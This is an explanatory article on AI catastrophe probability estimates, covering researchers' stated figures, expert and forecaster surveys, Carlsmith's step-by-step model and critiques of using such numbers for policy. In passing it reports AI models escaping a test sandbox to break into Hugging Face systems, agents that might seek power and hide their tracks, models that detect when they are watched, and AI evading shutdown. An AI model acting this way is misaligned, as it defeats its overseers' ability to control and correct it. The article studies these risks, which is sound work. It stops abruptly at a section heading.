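# Probability estimates of AI catastrophe and the argument that none is acceptable until control is shown

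## What the percentages refer to and what is in dispute

A catastrophe estimate, which AI researchers usually write as p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some comparably bad and permanent outcome. People who build AI have exchanged such figures for years, and many fall between 1 and 25 percent. None of the figures is based on measurement. They matter because they bear on whether, and on what conditions, companies should be allowed to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

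The figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

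Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it rather than fake, and he denied that private companies should decide alone whether to develop such systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He judged his two employers differently. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan (2026) quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as careful. He thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", a line from his thread that the blogger paddo (2026) quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*.

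The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic and leads its work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people want. He replied that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) printed both men's posts. Estimates of roughly this size were not new. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe.

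Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported. He did not explain how extinction would happen, but he worried that the technology might soon begin to improve itself. The low rating is consistent with the ten-year figure, which is mostly about machines that nobody has built yet. In its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, Anthropic defends its own low rating for present systems by claiming, among other things, that these particular models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to Hubinger's worry.

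A day after Coxon's post, Paul Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Christiano, who once ran language model alignment at OpenAI, gave his reasons at more length than Hubinger had. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) starts from OpenAI's forecast that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano's own guess ranges from several months to several years. Once AI does the research, he argues, each improvement in training yields more and better automated researchers, who make further improvements. If these gains outpace diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would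 be superintelligence.

The other half of Christiano's argument concerns motive. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as they can, and an agent trained that way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. Without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently, in which case "most people could die". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and described the numbers as subjective beliefs that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He thought the industry was not on track to bring the risk down to "an acceptable level", but did not say what level that would be.

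### Several outcomes under one word

Hubinger's figure is the probability that every human dies, while Christiano's is the probability of an "irreversible loss of control", with mass death as a possible result. A third researcher, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Newport quoted the whole sentence in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but Nolan's news report left out the parenthesis, so its readers would think Marks meant extinction alone.

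"Doom" can refer to at least three outcomes. The clearest is extinction. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose for good the ability to decide their own future; this need not involve any deaths. The third is mass death, which some people would count as doom and others would not, because a disaster might kill billions and still leave survivors who rebuild. Some speakers also include the collapse of civilization, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean any of these outcomes.

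"Extinction or permanent disempowerment" includes extinction, so a consistent person must give it at least as high a probability as extinction alone, and may give it a much higher one. The same person could consistently give 15 percent to the wider category and 2 percent to the narrower one. The choice of outcome can also affect whether a person counts as worried or sceptical. Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher and sceptic of the September alarm, wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or biological threats, were well worth debating.

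The headline numbers also combine two causes of catastrophe. People might use a powerful AI to build a weapon, or an AI might act against people's wishes. Evidence that a system obeys its operator is relevant to the second danger, but it doesn't address the danger of an operator who wants to cause a pandemic.

The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's is for ten years, and Christiano's are for one and three. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, once suggested 10 percent over 20 years, in a remark quoted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Amodei's 25 percent is usually quoted without a date. Converting the figures to yearly rates changes how they compare. Hubinger's 10 percent, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1 percent a year. Christiano gives 4 percent for the first year and 15 percent for all three,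 which leaves 11 points for the last two years out of the 96 that remain, or just under 6 percent a year. His 15 percent therefore describes a far more urgent danger than comparing 15 with 10 suggests. However, it refers to a wider outcome, and Hubinger gave only a lower bound and may not think that the risk spreads evenly.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Much of the remaining confusion comes from quoting conditional estimates without their condition. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that something else happens first, usually that someone builds superintelligence. An unconditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe within some period, whether or not that event occurs.

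Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if someone does. The chance of both is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent. A full estimate would also include the risk in the other 70 percent of cases, where weaker AI might still do terrible damage. If that risk is 1 percent, it adds 0.7 percentage points, for a total of 12.7 percent. The forecaster could honestly report either 40 percent or 12 percent, and a journalist could print either as the forecaster's p(doom).

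Forecasters with very different beliefs can also arrive at the same 12 percent. A second forecaster might think superintelligence 80 percent likely and catastrophe only 15 percent likely if it comes. A third might think superintelligence 12 percent likely and catastrophe certain if it comes. Research that halves the danger of each system would halve the second forecaster's total, but the third would think the only way to reduce the risk is not to build superintelligence. If rapid progress in AI raises the first forecaster's probability of superintelligence from 30 to 60 percent, the total doubles to 24 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

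Christiano's two estimates rest on different assumptions, so the lower, later one does not necessarily mean he became less worried. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported, he spoke of perhaps "up to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after" AI systems reach human level. His 2026 estimate of 15 percent does not assume human-level AI, so it also includes the chance that such systems arrive within three years. If he still held the earlier estimate (he has not said so), 15 percent would be consistent with a 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for any resulting catastrophe to occur within those three years.

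Bensinger and his co-authors write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. They say the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This claim is conditional and does not estimate how likely anyone is to build it.

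Much of the scepticism concerns the other factor. Lambert doubts that AI research on AI will lead to the runaway progress Christiano fears. He argues that human bottlenecks and limits in the models' intuition and creativity will persist, so self-improvement will be real but "lossy". Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Despite his low p(doom), he wants the companies to stop work on agents that they equip for hacking and leave to run for days without supervision, because he thinks such agents will do serious harm well short of extinction.

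Unconditional estimates are also hard to use as guides to policy because they include the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. Someone who expects governments to step in before dangerous systems arrive will report a lower number for that reason, so citing that number as grounds for governments to stay out would be circular.

### Control, and what anyone has shown about it

Control here means the ability of people to correct, restrict or shut down an AI system whatever the system does. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the barriers that should have kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Controls failed, but people could still step in, so the incident did not meet the second half of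 that definition. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, thinks incidents so far "have generally been security incidents" and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg declined to predict the future, and he granted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

Control and alignment are different. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre observed that parents are aligned with their children, and try hard to keep them safe, without being under their control. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about everything and still do as they are told. Hubinger's admission was about alignment, though Axios reported it as the lack of a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. But Christiano expects control of a superintelligence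 to fail unless alignment is more robust than it is now.

The claim that nobody has shown that people can control superintelligence is easily confused with the claim that people cannot control it. The first describes the state of the evidence, and a person can accept it while thinking that things will probably turn out fine. The second is about the machines themselves and needs its own argument. Similarly, a drug that has not been through trials has not been shown to be safe, but that does not mean it is poisonous. Hubinger's statement supports the first claim. Bensinger and his colleagues come closer to the second, but even they limit it to present understanding and methods.

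In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, published in September 2026, an OpenAI researcher argued that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if humans could not constrain them. If this is right, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of how a model would behave without such constraints, though this does not mean it would behave badly. The researcher finds what is already known about that behaviour alarming.

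### Three answers

Some people would set a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a stated harm above which an activity may not go ahead. Christiano's phrase "an acceptable level" seems to presuppose one. Anyone who takes this position has to name a number and say how an estimate could be good enough to compare with it. Because nobody can measure the probability directly, companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic has one for automating AI research and another for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

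Others would weigh the probability against the benefits. Lambert explicitly asks for this, at least for the disasters he takes seriously. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) discusses the dangers alongside the prospect of enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, and paddo notes that the pacing Amodei called for in September "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On this approach, no probability is acceptable or unacceptable in itself, and the judgment depends heavily on how much one values the benefits and everyone's survival.

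The remaining answer is to refuse to proceed until someone has shown that people would keep control. Safety advocates who defend this position do not need to settle whether the risk is 2 percent or 50 percent, because they place the burden of proof on the builder. Coxon leans toward this position, though he said only that a temporary ban may be necessary. The position depends on the claim that nobody has shown superintelligence to be controllable, not on the much stronger claim that control is impossible.

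## Where the estimates come from and how stable they are

Anyone who wants to hold AI companies to a risk threshold needs an estimate of the risk to compare with it. People produce these estimates by stating a personal judgement, surveying other people's judgements, running tournaments that reward good forecasts, or splitting a scenario into steps and multiplying the probabilities. All of these methods rely on judgement, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

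The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, surveys the panel regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1, 5 and 10 percent if it is rapid. The Institute published these figures in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which does not give the number of panellists who answered.

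"Slow" means that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. "Rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Panellists thought faster progress more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They also thought rapid progress would make AI the main threat of a catastrophe this large. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI alone.

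Both sets of figures are conditional, so anyone who wants a single number has to decide how likely each scenario is. Those probabilities are still missing. LEAP's first wave asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid. The Institute at first presented these as probabilities, but reworded its report after critics pointed out that they were predicted vote shares. A panellist who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" would give the same answer, 30, as one who is 99 percent sure.

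LEAP's outcome is mass death, of more than 800 million people, so a bloodless takeover by AI would not count.

People who work on AI risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a survey before a summit on existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more, which helps explain why the mean is so far above the median.

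The question did not mention AI. A respondent who feared nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have counted those risks too, so 25 percent is not strictly an estimate of AI risk, although most respondents were clearly thinking about AI. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction itself below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on the future, even if no present-day humans were still around.

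### What AI researchers answer

The best-known survey of AI researchers in general is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2022. Each respondent received one of three questions about catastrophe, chosen at random.

| Probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
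|---|---|---|---|
| from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| from human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group that saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The same thing happened in 2022, with the same medians of 5 and 10 percent.

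Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the researchers could not explain the 69-year gap. They took such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged forecasts, but argued that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

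The mean answer is about three times the median, so a reader also has to choose between them. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 72 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 20. The median describes the typical researcher, and it would not change if the highest answer rose from 72 to 99. The mean reflects how high that answer is, but a few extreme answers can dominate it. Newspapers usually print the median. "The typical AI researcher says 5 percent" is a fair summary of the median, but "AI researchers think the risk is 5 percent" hides a wide spread, since between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, depending on the question's wording.

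The medians have hardly moved over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers brought forward by 13 years the date they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. Their median for extinction or disempowerment stayed the same. These results are consistent because the two questions that appeared in both years set no deadline, and an earlier arrival need not make an eventual catastrophe more likely. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still lists those results as "coming soon".

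### A tournament in which few people changed their minds

A survey respondent may spend a few seconds on a question about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get people to think for longer, argue with one another and have a reason to be accurate. Some of the 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

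Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2100 for having been right, so for distant questions the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the organisers rewarded those who came closest. The method assumes that people who understand the crowd's opinion are also better at judging the world. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gave these medians:

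| Outcome from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. Within both groups, participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) gave lower estimates, and Hadshar thought this might justify giving their forecasts more weight. But superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The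 top-scoring fifth of the AI experts consisted of only five people.

Four months of argument produced little agreement, and "few minds were changed" even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some participants later blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

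The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, who had better discussions and spent eight weeks on a single topic. The median probability given to an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and fell from 25 to 20 percent among the eleven concerned experts. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the discussion. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the gap.

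The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts had in mind a different precedent, the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

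Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, including major falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance over the next thousand years and the concerned group 40 percent. The gap between the groups, more than a hundredfold for the period before 2100, nearly disappears over this longer period and broader set of outcomes. This makes it hard to call the sceptics relaxed about AI, and many of them found their own estimates worryingly high.

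In LEAP's ninth wave, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62 percent and the public gave 35 percent. The doubts superforecasters expressed in 2022 were about a more extreme outcome, that AI would kill nearly everyone this century.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These covered topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons, but none was about a catastrophe. The organisers hoped to learn from them whether good short-range forecasters tended to give high or low estimates of long-range risk.

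Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on that and three other AI tests an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

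The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports "overall performance parity" between experts and superforecasters across all 38 questions, so the results don't show that the worried experts deserve more trust. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts were also too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, by a wider margin than superforecasters. Experts in a field may expect faster progress in it, which happened to be right for AI.

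Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of long-run risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that then did not happen. That success is of little use for estimating extinction risk, because a rule that always predicts no change would score perfectly until extinction occurred. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's estimate to an individual's.

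The surprise about AI progress is evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive, and much less about how dangerous it would be. A follow-up survey after the tournament separated the two questions. The 78 superforecasters who answered it had given a median probability of 0.225 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100. They gave 1 percent when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour generally would exist by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. So even if the superforecasters had been completely wrong about timing and corrected for it, their estimate would still be far below the experts'.

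### Five percent or one in 15 million

The largest known wording effect in this field came from a public survey that the tournament's researchers ran alongside it. College-educated respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. That is about 750,000 times the median for others who answered in the form "1 in X", which was about 1 in 15 million.

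Besides asking for odds instead of percentages, the researchers first showed respondents examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, as AI Impacts explains. The median respondent rated the end of humanity as 50 times less likely than death by lightning. The examples may have lowered the answers, or the odds format may have done so by itself, because people see "one in a million" when they read about lotteries and percentages when they read about elections. Readers who discussed the result when the Institute announced it disagreed about which mattered more, and one proposed a version with more likely events as examples, such as a die landing on five.

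An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic answered that an effect this big could shrink a great deal and still matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' 3 percent estimate for AI extinction by a factor of only 100, the new estimate would be 0.03 percent.

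AI Impacts defends its median by arguing that a researcher whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would probably enter 0 or 1, not 5. It also considers it unlikely that the many answers of 10 percent or more were failed attempts to enter a tiny number. It knows of only one study that has found the effect, and notes that the lower answers are not necessarily better.

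These arguments work against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and write down the wrong one, but they are less effective against the idea that some respondents have no number in mind and take a cue from the answer format. That seems the most likely explanation for the public's answers, because a person with a real belief about extinction would not revise it by a factor of 750,000 when the format changed. So neither 5 percent nor 1 in 15 million is good evidence of what the public thinks. Whether the same explanation applies to experts is an open question, and giving a large group of them the same two questionnaires would do much to settle it.

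### Who answers

The people who agree to estimate the chance of human extinction may not be typical of their profession. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members have worried about AI for years. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent. Over the next four years, AI improved faster than almost anyone had forecast, yet in 2026 the Institute's LEAP experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at only 10 percent, even assuming rapid progress. Experts may have become less worried, but a change in who was answering is a simpler explanation.

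The main limitation of the 2026 summit survey is how its respondents were selected. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, told them to read memos by prominent believers in those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. According to the write-up, the sample leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention. The survey is therefore useful for learning what such people think, but it provides very little evidence about whether they are right.

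The 2023 survey of AI authors is harder to dismiss on these grounds, although only 15 percent of the people contacted took it. AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and it paid respondents. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They have no cause to promote, and their median estimate was also 5 percent.

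Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined how experts' familiarity with AI safety relates to their concern about catastrophe. He sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Many did not know basic AI safety terms. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The respondents least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

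People who learn the arguments may find them convincing, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. We can't tell which from Field's sample, because it was small and about 9 percent of it consisted of AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a fellowship in that field. These researchers would score high on both familiarity and concern even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so people on either side could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

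The 2023 survey is only loosely consistent with Field's result. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. If ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, the difference should be larger. In the Institute's eight-week project, sceptics who had spent a median of 80 hours on the question, and could state the other side's case, still gave estimates of about 0.1%.

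### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

When a researcher gives only a number, as Hubinger did with his 10 percent, nobody else can check the reasoning behind it. Field reports that one prominent computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the probability at 99 percent, while another, Yann LeCun, thinks it is effectively zero. An outsider comparing these two figures can only choose whom to believe.

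Splitting the estimate into steps at least shows where people disagree. The standard example is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith considered AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with a realistic grasp of how the world works. He then gave six claims about the years up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

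0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The table below gives the total, 5.1 percent on his figures, when one step changes and the rest stay as they are.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
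| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | – | 5.4% |

A change of 10 points matters most where the starting figure is low, because going from 40 to 50 percent raises the total by a quarter, while going from 80 to 90 raises it by only an eighth. No single change of this size moves the result very far, but changing every step in the same direction does. If a more pessimistic reader adds 10 points to each of the first five steps and treats the last as certain, the total is 12.7 percent. If a more optimistic reader takes 10 points off every step, it is 1.6 percent. The two readers differ by at most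 20 points on any step, yet the first thinks the danger is about eight times as great as the second does.

Carlsmith tried his own low and high values and got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood" and on which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent without publishing new figures for the steps in the report. Modest changes to the steps would have been enough, since raising both of the 40 percent steps to 57 percent doubles the total.

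Adding steps also tends to lower the total, because people dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can reach at most 53 percent with six steps and 35 percent with ten, however strong the case. Each answer should also assume that the earlier steps have come true, which is hard to imagine properly. By the fifth step, AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite any earlier warnings. A reader who takes that scenario seriously might put the chance that people then lose control for good at 70 percent instead of 40, which would raise the total to 9 percent.

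Using fewer steps does not fix this bias, because a shorter argument can leave some of its conditions unstated. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. He deliberately kept his figures consistent, so the match is not independent support, and he did not think the exercise did much to remove the bias.

His product is a lower bound even for the kind of disaster he had in mind, since AI systems might seize power even if one of the six claims is false. He thought this possibility added another percentage point or two. The calculation also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them. But he saw reasons the estimate might be too high. He suspected that very specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he noted that he and the people he discussed the subject with most were "heavily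 selected" for being concerned about it. The sceptics in the 2023 project had a similar doubt about the whole approach. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more.

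## Whether numbers this uncertain can guide policy

A government that wanted to act on a catastrophe estimate would have to pick one from a range in which the highest figures are thousands of times the lowest, and it could not check any of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it should use none. They object to a state restricting people because of a number it cannot explain to them, though not to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them privately. One of their examples is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company harmed by the restriction could reasonably ask why the risk is 10 percent and not 0.01 percent, and the government could only answer that some forecasters think so.

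### Counting, theory and judgement

The usual way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI-caused extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project supports them, since its two sides reasoned from different precedents and eight weeks of discussion did not settle which was right.

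A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No recorded asteroid impact has ended a civilization, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. The closest attempts use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and they do not address loss of control. Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and multiplied their probabilities, but he chose each probability by judgement rather than deriving it from a theory.

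The only remaining basis for these estimates is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The forecasters' written reasons did not reassure Narayanan and Kapoor. Some forecasters imagined an AI that persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or one that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

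Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to justify a forecaster's estimates of rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. For the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score, each would have to answer roughly a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and roughly a trillion under another.

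These totals are so large partly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. A list of only rare events would reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks much sooner. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, either the figures were too high or something with a probability of just under 5 percent has occurred. But a forecaster who is accurate about rare bankruptcies may still be very inaccurate about extinction, and no scoring rule can solve that problem.

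A new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, tries to narrow this gap. It uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest kind below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in including smaller disasters, because people can observe them and might learn something about the larger ones. Physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody knows whether an AI takeover would be a bigger version of an ordinary AI accident or a different kind of event. If it is different, a good record on accidents would be little evidence about the risk of a takeover.

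### The authority of a percentage

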